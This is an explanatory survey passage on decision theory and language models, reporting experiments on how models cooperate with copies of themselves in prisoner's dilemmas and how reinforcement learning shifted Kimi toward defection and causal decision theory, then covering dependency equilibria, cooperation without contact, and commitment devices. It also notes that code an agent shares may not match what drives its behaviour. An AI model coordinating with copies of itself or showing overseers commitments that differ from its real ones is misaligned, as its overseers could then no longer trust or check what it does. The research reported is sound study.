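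The source of the scores made surprisingly little difference, even though the prompt encouraged the models to consider it. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma generally treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to superstition. But cooperating at 100% could be reasonable, because two systems that matched on every toss in a long series might well share a random number generator, or much more. That wouldn't explain why Gemini and Claude responded to random scores more generally.

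Other changes in wording had effects that are hard to justify. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped defecting at the highest scores once the prompt named any source for the score. Models that respond in these ways may be reacting to the suggestion that the players are similar rather than to evidence that they are.

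In a further test, each model estimated for itself how similar it was to another model. It saw the other model's answers and reasoning on a set of questions, but not its own answers. The researchers compared these estimates with scores from a formula, which usually measured how often the two models gave the same answer. The estimates and scores differed most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the models often disagreed. The formula gave low scores there, but the models still judged themselves to be quite similar. The estimates fell when the researchers showed the models only the answers.

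The models scored higher with their own similarity estimates, averaging 1.62 points. With the formula's scores from the exam, they defected almost all the time and averaged 1.02, barely more than the 1 point each player gets when both defect. If both players overestimate their similarity and cooperate as a result, both gain, and they do act alike, as they believed they would. But a model that defects at every level of similarity, as GPT 5.4 mini does, would gain even more by exploiting such players.

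Most of the models tested are smaller or cheaper than those that do best on DTBench, so Fable 5's 98% on the capability questions doesn't show how it would respond to these scores. Kundu and colleagues warn that the behaviour may not persist if later models are more critical of where such a score comes from.

### Which theory models endorse

Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote, found that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably. Oesterheld and colleagues had already observed this trend in their dataset. The cause is unclear. More capable models might favour EDT because they understand the arguments better, or because they have read more text by people who reject CDT.

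A model can agree with EDT on the benchmark and still prefer another theory, because FDT gives the same answers to many of the questions. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* asked models which theory they thought was correct. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 answers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 mostly preferred FDT or updateless decision theory when it rejected CDT.

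### Training a model against its own copies

The same note describes an August 2026 experiment on whether training can change these views. It used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. Kimi played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. In one version, two stallholders at a one-day fair each chose whether to hold or slash their prices, and Kimi was told in the prompt that the other stallholder was another instance of the same model reading the same sheet.

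The researchers wrote 32 such prompts, chosen so that Kimi's initial rate of cooperation varied between them. At each step of training, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. Each answer's grade was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15 answers to that prompt. Training then reinforced answers graded above the average for their prompt and discouraged those below it.

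Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperator faces 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, so its grade is

(11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 ≈ 0.47

A defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, so its grade is

(12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

The average grade over the 16 answers is 0.75. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though every answer would have received a grade of 1 if all 16 had cooperated. The same happens with any other mixture of cooperation and defection.

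| Cooperators out of 16 | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Defecting always earns 17/15, or about 1.13, more than cooperating. The group's average is the number of cooperators divided by 16, so it falls towards zero as defection spreads. If all the answers cooperate, each grade equals the average and training neither reinforces nor discourages them, but a single defection is enough to start the spread of defection.

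The grade compares two acts while holding the other answers fixed, as a follower of CDT would. Each update changes the model that will produce all 16 answers at the next step, so the choices change together during training, but no individual answer's grade reflects this.

Before training had much effect, Kimi could recognise the dependence and act on it. In a sample from the first step, it first reasoned that slashing prices was better whatever the other vendor did. It then considered that an identical instance would reach the same conclusion, and after going back and forth it held its price. It also remarked that puzzles of this kind are often designed to elicit cooperation with a copy, so it may have been partly guessing what the prompt's author wanted. In a sample from step 35, halfway through training, it still argued that two identical instances would choose alike.

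Training converged after 70 steps. Across 1,000 samples, Kimi was then 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from agreeing with neither to agreeing only with CDT. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT switched. The questions covered more than the dilemma Kimi had practised, so the change extended to its more abstract views.

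These views depended heavily on how the question was worded. Asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. Asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. LessWrong's users mostly favour cooperating, so the trained model's answers conflict. Judging by its reasoning, the mention of LessWrong led Kimi to go back through the argument for cooperating and accept it. Kimi could still produce that argument after training, but training had changed how often it accepted it.

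Kimi may have learned to defect and then endorsed the theory that people associate with defecting. Alternatively, training may have reinforced causal reasoning itself, which Kimi then applied to other questions. The change in its answers is compatible with both explanations.

The researchers claim only to have shown that such an effect is possible. They used a very simple environment, designed to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train production models in games that directly mirror the twin dilemma. More general training with several agents could create a similar pressure. That pressure might be much weaker and noisier, but developers may also do far more of this training. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice, and they suggest that developers might easily override it by training a model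 towards the attitudes they want. They propose that one team try to produce the effect under more realistic conditions while another tests ways to prevent it.

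## Which outcomes can players reach when their choices depend on each other?

Training pushed Kimi towards mutual defection, which is also what standard game theory predicts in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The prediction comes from the idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing her own strategy while the others kept theirs. To check this, a player compares her options using the same probabilities for each of what the others will do. If she thinks her opponent will cooperate with probability 0.6, she uses that number to evaluate both cooperating and defecting.

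This treats the opponent's choice as probabilistically independent of the player's own. The usual justification is that players who choose separately have no causal effect on each other. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, call this inference a fallacy, because two events can be correlated through a common cause without affecting each other. They point to the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the two prisoners have had a long career of joint crimes, so each could have come to see the other's decisions as linked to her own. Separate cells stop them from influencing each other, but they have no reason to give up those beliefs.

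### Beliefs about a rival's response

Economists considered a related idea in the 1920s, when Arthur Bowley analysed markets with two sellers. Each firm could have a belief about how its rival's output would respond to its own, which economists later called a conjectural variation. Suppose that production costs nothing and that the price is 120 minus the two firms' total output. Each firm believes that its rival will produce *v* extra units for every extra unit of its own. If both choose the most profitable output given this belief, each produces

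*q* = 120 / (3 + *v*)

| Expected response *v* | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |

Firms that expect no response from a rival reach the Nash equilibrium, while those that expect the rival to match their output unit for unit produce as little as they would if they colluded.

The standard objection is that if both firms choose their outputs once and at the same time, neither can respond to the other, so any *v* other than zero describes a reaction that cannot happen. If the firms meet repeatedly, an economist should model the repetition directly.

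This objection assumes that *v* describes a causal reaction. If two managers reason alike, one who decides to produce an extra unit has evidence that the other has decided the same, even if neither observes the other. But that manager needs a reason to think that they reason alike, and can't just assume a convenient value of *v*.

### Dependency equilibrium

A dependency equilibrium allows for such evidence in any game. Let *p* be a joint probability distribution over all the players' acts, and let *u*ᵢ be player *i*'s utility. Write *s*ᵢ for one of her acts and *s*₋ᵢ for a combination of acts by the others. If *p* gives every act a positive probability, it is a dependency equilibrium when, for every player *i* and any two of her acts *s*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ′,

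Σ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) × *p*(*s*₋ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ′, *s*₋ᵢ) × *p*(*s*₋ᵢ | *s*ᵢ′)

where both sums run over everything the others might do. Each act has its own conditional probabilities, whereas a Nash equilibrium uses the same probabilities on both sides. Since the condition also holds with the two acts swapped, all of a player's acts must be equally good in this case.

The formula fails if *p* gives some act a probability of zero, because the probabilities conditional on that act are undefined. This matters for an outcome such as certain mutual cooperation, where defecting has probability zero. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, solves the problem with limits. In the version that he and his colleagues later use, *p* is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions with two properties:

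- Each distribution gives every act a positive probability, and the sequence converges to *p*.
- For every player, each act that has positive probability under *p* has a conditional expected utility whose limit is at least as high as that of any other act.

Mutual cooperation qualifies in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Suppose that both players cooperate with probability 1 − 1/*r* and both defect with probability 1/*r*, where *r* is 2, 3, 4 and so on. A player who cooperates can be sure that the other does too, so she expects 2. A player who defects can be sure that the other does too, so she expects 1. Cooperating is therefore better for every *r*, and the distributions converge to certain mutual cooperation as *r* grows.

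Suppose instead that each player independently cooperates with probability 1/*r*. As *r* grows, the value of cooperating, 2/*r*, falls towards 0 and the value of defecting, 1 + 2/*r*, falls towards 1, so mutual defection also qualifies.

The two equilibria differ in what the players believe about an act they are certain not to take. If defectors believed their opponents would match a switch to cooperation, they would prefer to switch. But the definition requires only some sequence that works, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

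There are also equilibria between these extremes. In one family, each player cooperates with probability *x*.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | *x*(1 + *x*)/2 | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 |
| Player defects | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 | (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2 |

If she cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2, which falls to *x*/2 if she defects. The difference is one half for every *x*, which is exactly the influence that leaves a player indifferent in this game, so both acts are worth 1 + *x*.

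Spohn and colleagues also describe unequal equilibria. Suppose both players cooperate, both defect, or only the first defects, each with probability one-third. Whether they consider cooperating or defecting, the first player expects a payoff of 2 and the second expects 1. Neither can expect to do better by choosing differently.

In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, the players' acts can also be correlated, for example because a mediator privately recommends an act to each player. But a player's probabilities for the others' acts stay fixed when she considers disobeying her recommendation, so the only correlated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

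### Does mutual dependence require a causal loop?

Spohn first thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 and dismissed them as nonsense. If Bob sees Ann's choice before making his own, his choice can causally depend on hers. But in a dependency equilibrium, Ann's choice also seems to depend on Bob's, and the two choices cannot cause each other.

He later replied that leaving something out of a model can make one thing appear to cause another. Suppose a shared past has shaped Ann's and Bob's states of mind, and each state of mind causes its owner's act. If a theorist removes everything except the two acts, they will still be correlated, and one may appear to cause the other, although in the full model they only have a common cause.

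Standard decision models leave out the cause of an act because they treat the act as something the agent sets from outside the model. Spohn includes the agent's decision situation, meaning her beliefs and desires at the time, as the cause of her act. In Newcomb's problem, this situation can cause both the agent's choice and the prediction. Spohn uses this common cause to defend taking one box within causal decision theory, although he had argued for taking both since 1978.

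The reply shows that mutual dependence need not involve a causal loop, but it is less clear that a player should act on that dependence. The players' choices also had a common cause in the example of the trusting and suspicious towns, yet someone who knew her own town gained nothing by cooperating. Ann might similarly know her own state of mind, treat Bob's as settled, and observe that defecting gets her 1 more whatever he does.

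Spohn and colleagues avoid this argument by comparing states of mind instead of the acts chosen within a given state of mind. They call a pattern of linked states stable if every state with positive probability does at least as well, in conditional expectation, as the player's other possible states. This resembles judging a policy by how well its followers do. A follower of causal decision theory could accept the whole causal account and still defect. The researchers don't take a side between causal and evidential decision theory.

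### How many outcomes qualify

Dependence can also keep players in a bad outcome. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if they choose differently. Suppose each player is certain that the other will choose the opposite of what she chooses. She then expects 0 from either choice and has no reason to change, so choosing differently is a dependency equilibrium.

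No player can expect less than her security level, which is the most she can guarantee herself with a single act whatever the others do. This level is 0 in Hi-Lo and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Spohn and colleagues prove that a combination of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium.

Suppose a distribution almost always produces the better combination and otherwise produces the worse equilibrium. If a player considers an act that isn't part of the better combination, that act is evidence that the players are in the worse equilibrium. She can expect no more there than the equilibrium gives her, so she does better by keeping to her part of the better combination. This works even though the game is played once and without punishment. Players can reach a similar range of outcomes in repeated games through punishment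 in later rounds, and in program equilibria through code that they can read.

One way to choose among these equilibria is to rule out any equilibrium if another is better for at least one player and worse for none. This leaves mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and High in Hi-Lo. It doesn't help when the players want different outcomes.

In a small version of the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $4 either evenly or three to one in his own favour, and a responder accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. Spohn and colleagues define dependency equilibria only for simultaneous choices, so in their version she decides without seeing the offer. The uneven split with acceptance is the only Nash equilibrium, but both accepted splits are dependency equilibria. The even split is stable if the proposer thinks the chance of rejection is at least one in three if he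 offers the uneven one, because he would then expect at most $3 × 2/3 = $2, which is what he gets from the even split.

With a finer choice of offers, every division of the money is a dependency equilibrium. If both players maximise conditional expected utility, an adviser could publicly recommend any division and neither player would have a reason to depart from it. The proposer and the responder would each prefer advice that gives them a larger share.

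### Cooperation between agents who cannot interact

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in evidential cooperation in large worlds, where distant civilisations that reason alike would compromise between their values without any contact. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a game with *n* players. A player's type specifies her values and what she can do to further each type's values. She knows her own type but is uncertain about the other players' types.

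The expected utility of a player of type *t* is

EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*)

Here *u*(*t*′, *t*) is the utility that a player of type *t*′ produces for type *t*, and *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any other player having type *t*′. The formula assumes that contributions from different places add up, so it doesn't apply to someone who cares about average happiness across the universe, for example.

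In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to be either of two types. A player who cooperates produces 2 for each type, while one who defects produces 3 for her own type and nothing for the other. Suppose all players make the same choice. With only one other player, who has a 0.5 chance of sharing her type, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to her and defecting is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so even perfect dependence gives her no reason to cooperate. With ten others, cooperating is worth 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 and defecting is worth 3 + 10 × 0.5 × 3 = 18, so cooperating is better.

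When there are many other players, a player's own sacrifice matters little. The larger loss comes from others who share her values, because her cooperation is evidence that they will also cooperate and so do less for those values. She has to weigh this loss against what she gains from players with different values.

The strength of the dependence enters as a probability that another player uses the same decision procedure. Treutlein assumes for simplicity that everyone else decides independently. Let *c* be this probability for players who share her values and *c*′ for those who don't. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worthwhile when

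(*n* − 1) × (*c*′ − *c*/2) > 1

If both probabilities are 1%, she should cooperate when there are more than 200 other players. Weak dependence is therefore enough to make cooperating worthwhile in a large universe, provided it extends to players with different values. If *c*′ is less than half of *c*, cooperating isn't worthwhile however many players there are. DiGiovanni doubts such cooperation because of this possibility.

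Treutlein does not try to explain what makes distant agents' decisions dependent or how anyone could tell that they are. Spohn's account doesn't explain this dependence, because these agents have no shared past. Treutlein suggests that it may be logical and come from the similarity of their decision procedures. His equilibria also require the players to have the same beliefs about how their acts are related. He considers this too restrictive unless something, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation, could produce that agreement.

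### What is left to bargain over

Treutlein extends Spohn's result to players who are uncertain about one another's types. A combination of definite strategies is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as a Nash equilibrium does. He concludes that the concept alone does little to narrow down what players should expect from each other, so he treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem.

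In a simple case without this uncertainty, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total that the two of them spend on her aims. Spending on Bob's aims has diminishing returns in each place. If Alice spends *a* on his aims and Bob spends *b*, his utility is √(2*a*) + √(2*b*). For a given total, his utility is highest when they each spend half.

| | Spent on Bob's aims | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
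|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues only their own aims | 5, all by Bob | 10 | 3.16 |
| Compromise that gives Alice all the gains | 1.25 by each | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 by each | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Compromise that gives Bob all the gains | 2.5 by each | 10 | 4.47 |

Any equal contribution between 1.25 and 2.5 leaves neither Alice nor Bob worse off than if they had ignored each other, so all of these compromises can be dependency equilibria. Alice prefers smaller contributions to Bob's aims, and Bob prefers larger ones.

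The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Treutlein thinks this solution could serve as a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to find it the obvious one. The solution follows from plausible axioms, and several models of how self-interested players negotiate also lead to it. A rival rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. The two rules give nearly the same result in this example but can diverge, especially with more players. Treutlein found more than ten times as many papers on Nash's solution as on its rival, but concedes that this may be partly because Nash's came first and he is better known.

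Even if the players agree on the rule, they need to know what would happen without a compromise. In ordinary bargaining, this is the outcome if talks fail, but these players never talk. Treutlein considers one default in which everyone pursues only their own aims, and another in which each player picks a fallback act that improves her bargaining position. The second can lead to a compromise that leaves some players worse off than if they had all ignored each other. He leaves the choice of default open. A subgroup may also do better by compromising only among themselves.

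The players may be unable to settle their beliefs before they bargain. To choose a compromise, Alice has to work out what Bob would do if she chose it, while Bob is trying to work out the same thing about her. Treutlein therefore doubts that either can first form these conditional probabilities and then pick the best act. One player's commitment to respond in a certain way may affect what probabilities the other should have.

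Players who fail to coordinate can end up worse off. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of two players chooses a pair of payoffs that adds up to 1, one for herself and one for the other player. Each player then receives the sum of the two payoffs chosen for her, and without a compromise both get 0. The Nash bargaining solution gives each player 1, but they can reach it in many ways. Both could choose 0.5 for each player, or each could take 2 for herself and impose a loss of 1 on the other. If the first player takes 2 while the second splits equally, the first gets 2.5 and the second loses 0.5, although each chose an act that belongs to a fair compromise. Players can avoid such a mismatch by exchanging messages or making commitments, but they can also use these to push for the compromise they prefer.

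## Why does it matter in bargaining that a dependence is communicated?

If one player will do X when another does Y, this can influence the other player's choice only if she learns of it and believes it before she chooses. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than that. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather go without the house. If the seller knows about the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale, she will accept $16,000.

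Now suppose she doesn't know about the bet and holds out for $19,000. Without the bet, the buyer would have accepted this and gained $1,000, but now he has to walk away. The bet has removed some of his options without affecting her choice, so it has left him worse off.

The seller also has to believe that the bet will hold. She could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave him with nothing. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people.

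Schelling illustrates why timing matters with a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter and whose offers bind them as soon as they sign. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may have committed to different prices, and then there is no sale. Each would like to sign first, which can start a race. But if the seller knows that the buyer cannot receive letters, she knows that committing first won't deter him from making his own commitment. She can then prevent a deadlock only by not committing herself, so the buyer benefits from being unable to receive letters.

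### Threats and promises

A threat is a commitment to respond in a certain way. In an example from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), a man chooses between two acts and a woman then responds. If he chooses act I, her best response gives him 2 and her 1. If he chooses act II, he gets 1 and she does better. She therefore threatens to answer act I with a response that leaves both with nothing.

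If he thinks she will carry out the threat with probability *b*, act I is worth 2(1 − *b*) to him and act II is worth 1. If he picks whichever act is worth more to him, he chooses act II when *b* is above one half. Other game theorists had argued that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt its target more than the person making it. Schelling replies that the harm to her makes no difference once her target believes she has left herself no choice.

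Binding oneself and telling the other side about it are separate steps. The woman first binds herself, which changes what she will do. She then truthfully tells the man what she will do, like someone who warns a trespasser that she will call the police. If she hadn't bound herself, she would be bluffing, and if she didn't tell him, he would have no reason to change his mind.

Promises also have to be communicated. Schelling describes a robber with six bullets who is holding up twenty men. The men could overpower him if they were willing to lose six of their number, but they could avoid any deaths by convincing him that they will attack unless he surrenders and will spare him if he does. They can't do this by talking if he understands only a foreign language. They also fail if he can show that he would be unable to believe their promise.

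Being hard to reach can protect someone from threats. Schelling points out that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't contact the family. A mandatory secret ballot protects voters in a similar way, because someone who can't prove how she voted is a poor target for bribes and threats. But the potential victim has to be unreachable before the other side commits itself. If the kidnapper has already committed himself to carrying out his threat, the family gains nothing by being out of town when his messenger arrives.

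Some people would like to communicate a fact but cannot. A prisoner under torture may not know the secret his captors want. If he could prove this, they would have no reason to continue, but his denial doesn't prove it, because a prisoner who knew the secret would also deny knowing it.

### What the hitchhiker's honesty is worth

Parfit's hitchhiker shows how much can depend on the channel. The agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000 if the driver leaves her in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he judges that she will pay him $1,000 when they get there. Let *q* be the probability that he judges correctly, whether or not she is someone who would pay. A policy of paying is worth

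*q* × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $999,000 × *q*

and a policy of refusing is worth

(1 − *q*) × $1,000,000.

Paying is the better policy when *q* is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025.

| Driver's accuracy *q* | Value of being someone who pays | Value of being someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.501 | $500,499 | $499,000 |
| 0.6 | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 0.99 | $989,010 | $10,000 |

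When *q* is 0.5, the driver's prediction is no better than a coin toss. Being someone who pays doesn't improve the agent's chance of rescue, and it costs her $500 on average. The threshold is slightly lower than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because she pays only if he has rescued her, while someone who takes one box always gives up the $1,000.

The driver has to be accurate about both kinds of people. Let *h* be the chance that he rescues someone who would pay and *f* the chance that he rescues someone who wouldn't. Paying is the better policy when

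*h* − *f* > *h*/1,000.

Suppose that 99% of hitchhikers would pay and that the driver assumes they all will. He is right 99% of the time, but *h* and *f* are both 1, so a hitchhiker who pays him loses $1,000 and gains nothing by it.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that followers of CDT and EDT would refuse to pay once in the city, because they would have nothing to gain. They can foresee this in the desert, so they can't honestly say they will pay, and a driver who detects lies leaves them behind. A follower of FDT pays. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she gets the benefit of a binding commitment without the planning and expense of making one.

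FDT gives her a reason to keep her word, but she still depends on the driver's ability to see that she will. If he can't tell who is honest, he may leave her in the desert and rescue a follower of CDT who can show him an enforceable contract.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that paying the driver is equivalent to taking one box when both boxes are transparent and full. If the agent takes the $1,000 whenever she sees that the other box is empty, each policy is worth exactly $1,000 more than in the desert, so the threshold is still 0.50025. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this may be because refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

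### Showing what one would do

The parts of a policy that an agent never acts out are the hardest to show. A threat that succeeds doesn't have to be carried out, so a country that has made ten threats and got its way each time has given nobody any evidence about whether it was bluffing. The driver has a similar problem, because he has to decide whether to take the agent to the city before he can see how she behaves there.

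The agent could just say that she will pay. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Someone who intends to refuse has as much reason to say "I will pay" as someone who intends to pay, so the driver can learn something from the words only because he can detect lies. Schelling contrasts talk with moves, which reveal more because they involve a visible loss or risk, or reduce a player's later choices. Cheap talk is more useful when the players want to coordinate, for example when they would both be happy to sign any of several contracts but have to sign the same one.

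An agent with a reputation to protect has more to lose by breaking its word. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has to maintain its reputation for later accidents. Schelling explains that this works only if others learn both what the company threatened and what it eventually did, so an opponent can weaken the threat by keeping the negotiations secret. Others can also infer little from a reputation about situations that have never arisen. For example, a firm that nobody has ever defied has no record of how it responds to defiance.

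A binding contract can cover such a situation. If the hitchhiker signs an agreement to forfeit $5,000 unless she pays the driver $1,000, she will pay even if she follows CDT. But the contract covers only the circumstances it describes. It also requires someone who can tell whether she paid, will enforce the penalty, and won't agree to cancel it.

Readable code can show what an agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise. PrudentBot relies on this when it checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot. However, DiGiovanni and Clifton warn in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that the code an agent shares may not be the code that controls its behaviour. They add that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so systems from different developers may not understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.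 Revealing strategies or source code may also be impractical, according to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025).

Cryptography might reduce how much an agent has to reveal. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a "commit-then-prove" scheme, in which someone irrevocably commits to secret information and can later prove statements about it. An agent might use it to prove that her program pays drivers who rescue her, while keeping the rest of the program secret. She would still have to show that she will act on that program.

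An accurate predictor needs no message. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't have to announce that she will take one box, because the predictor has already worked it out. This can help an agent who can't prove her intentions, but it also gives her less control, because she can't choose which parts of her policy the predictor learns and may have no chance to correct a mistake.

Economists have disagreed about whether a commitment can matter if the other side never sees it. Suppose a player gives secret instructions to an agent who will play for her. According to *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), Katz and Shapiro argued that such instructions could not really change a game's equilibrium, while Fershtman and Kalai argued that they could have large effects if one considers only certain refined equilibria. In either case, the other player can respond only to the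 instructions he expects, so he cannot react if she secretly changes them.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who visibly commits to cooperating whatever the other player does gives him no reason to cooperate. With the earlier payoffs, he gets 3 by defecting against her and only 2 by cooperating. To give him a reason, she has to commit to cooperating only if he cooperates.

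Such commitments can be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 lower than the other. A similar problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma if one player commits to matching the other's act and the other commits to doing the opposite. If both commit to matching, their commitments don't settle what happens, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with them.

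Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of the act that results from it. They call the thing that a player commits to a device. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two players' devices, a function *R* gives their acts:

*R*(*d*₁, *d*₂) = (first player's act, second player's act)

Each shop's advertisement could promise to undercut the price printed in the other's. If both print $500, both shops sell at $450.

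Another of their examples is a divorce with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The husband and wife can each be cooperative or aggressive, and each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Suppose the husband has hired a flexible lawyer. The table uses the same payoffs as before.

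| Wife's choice | What happens | Wife's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | Both sides cooperate | 2 |
| Tough lawyer | Both sides are aggressive | 1 |
| No lawyer, aggressive | Both sides are aggressive | 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperative | Only the husband's side is aggressive | 0 |

The wife does best by hiring a flexible lawyer too, because the lawyers know each other's types. If the husband's lawyer mistook a tough lawyer for a flexible one, he would cooperate, and the wife would get 3 by hiring the tough one.

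Kalai and colleagues consider two-player games in which each player has a finite number of acts. They assume that both players know which devices are available and that each device can respond to the other player's choice of device. Commitment is voluntary, so a player can also choose an act without using such a device, and the other player's device then can't respond to which act she chose. They prove that for every such game, there is a set of devices with which the players can reach, in some equilibrium, any payoffs possible in the game that give each player at least what she could get if the other tried to hold her payoff down.

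This includes payoffs that the players can reach only by randomising together. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. They could average 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who fights. If they randomised separately, the best equal result would be an average of 3.125 each, which they would get by each fighting with probability 5/8.

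They can toss the coin without a mediator. Each submits a plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback act. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The first player fights if the result is below 0.5, and otherwise the second player does. As long as one player picks her number at random, the other can't bias the result. If the plans don't match, both use their fallback act, which is to fight, so someone who submits a different plan gets at most 2.

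The players still have to agree on which plan to submit, since the theorem doesn't determine this. Kalai and colleagues suggest that cheap talk can help, as it does when a buyer and a seller choose a contract from a large pile in an estate agent's office.

A player's choice of device can also convey information. In another example from the same paper, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. One player lives in the first place and the other in the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at her own home. Without communication, they can find it at most two times in three. Suppose each can choose between a "stubborn" device, which sends her home, and a "flexible" one, which sends her to the other's home if the other's device is stubborn and to the third place if both are flexible. If each chooses the stubborn device only when the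 treasure is at her home, they always meet in the right place, because each player's device responds to a choice that reveals whether the treasure is at the other's home.

### Revealing information on condition

Both players in the treasure game want to share what they know, but a player in a bargain may want to reveal one fact without revealing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider two countries close to war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong or weak.

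This can lead to war. Suppose country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, the territory is worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war, so it will accept no less, while a weak one will accept 0.2. Either type accepts an offer of 0.6, which leaves country 1 with 0.4. If country 1 offers 0.2 instead, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak, but when country 2 is strong they fight, and country 1 expects only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The low offer is better for country 1 on average if the chance that country 2 is weak exceeds one-third. Country 1 then makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 rejects it and fights.

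Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover where its weak point is. Country 1 knows only that the weak point is in one of two places. It won't guess, because it would lose more from attacking the wrong place than it would gain from attacking the right one. If it learned the location, it would attack. A strong country 2 would then get 0.6 minus the damage from the attack, which is worse for it than going to war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

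A conditional device solves this problem. Country 2 commits to admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. A division that gives 0.65 to a strong country 2 and 0.35 to country 1 is better for both than war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this to any number of players, each of whom has private information. They assume that:

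- the players agree on how likely each combination of private information is before they learn their own;
- a player can refuse to reveal her information but cannot fake it;
- each player's device can respond to the others' devices when it selects an act and when it decides whom to inform;
- all the players can observe a trustworthy random signal.

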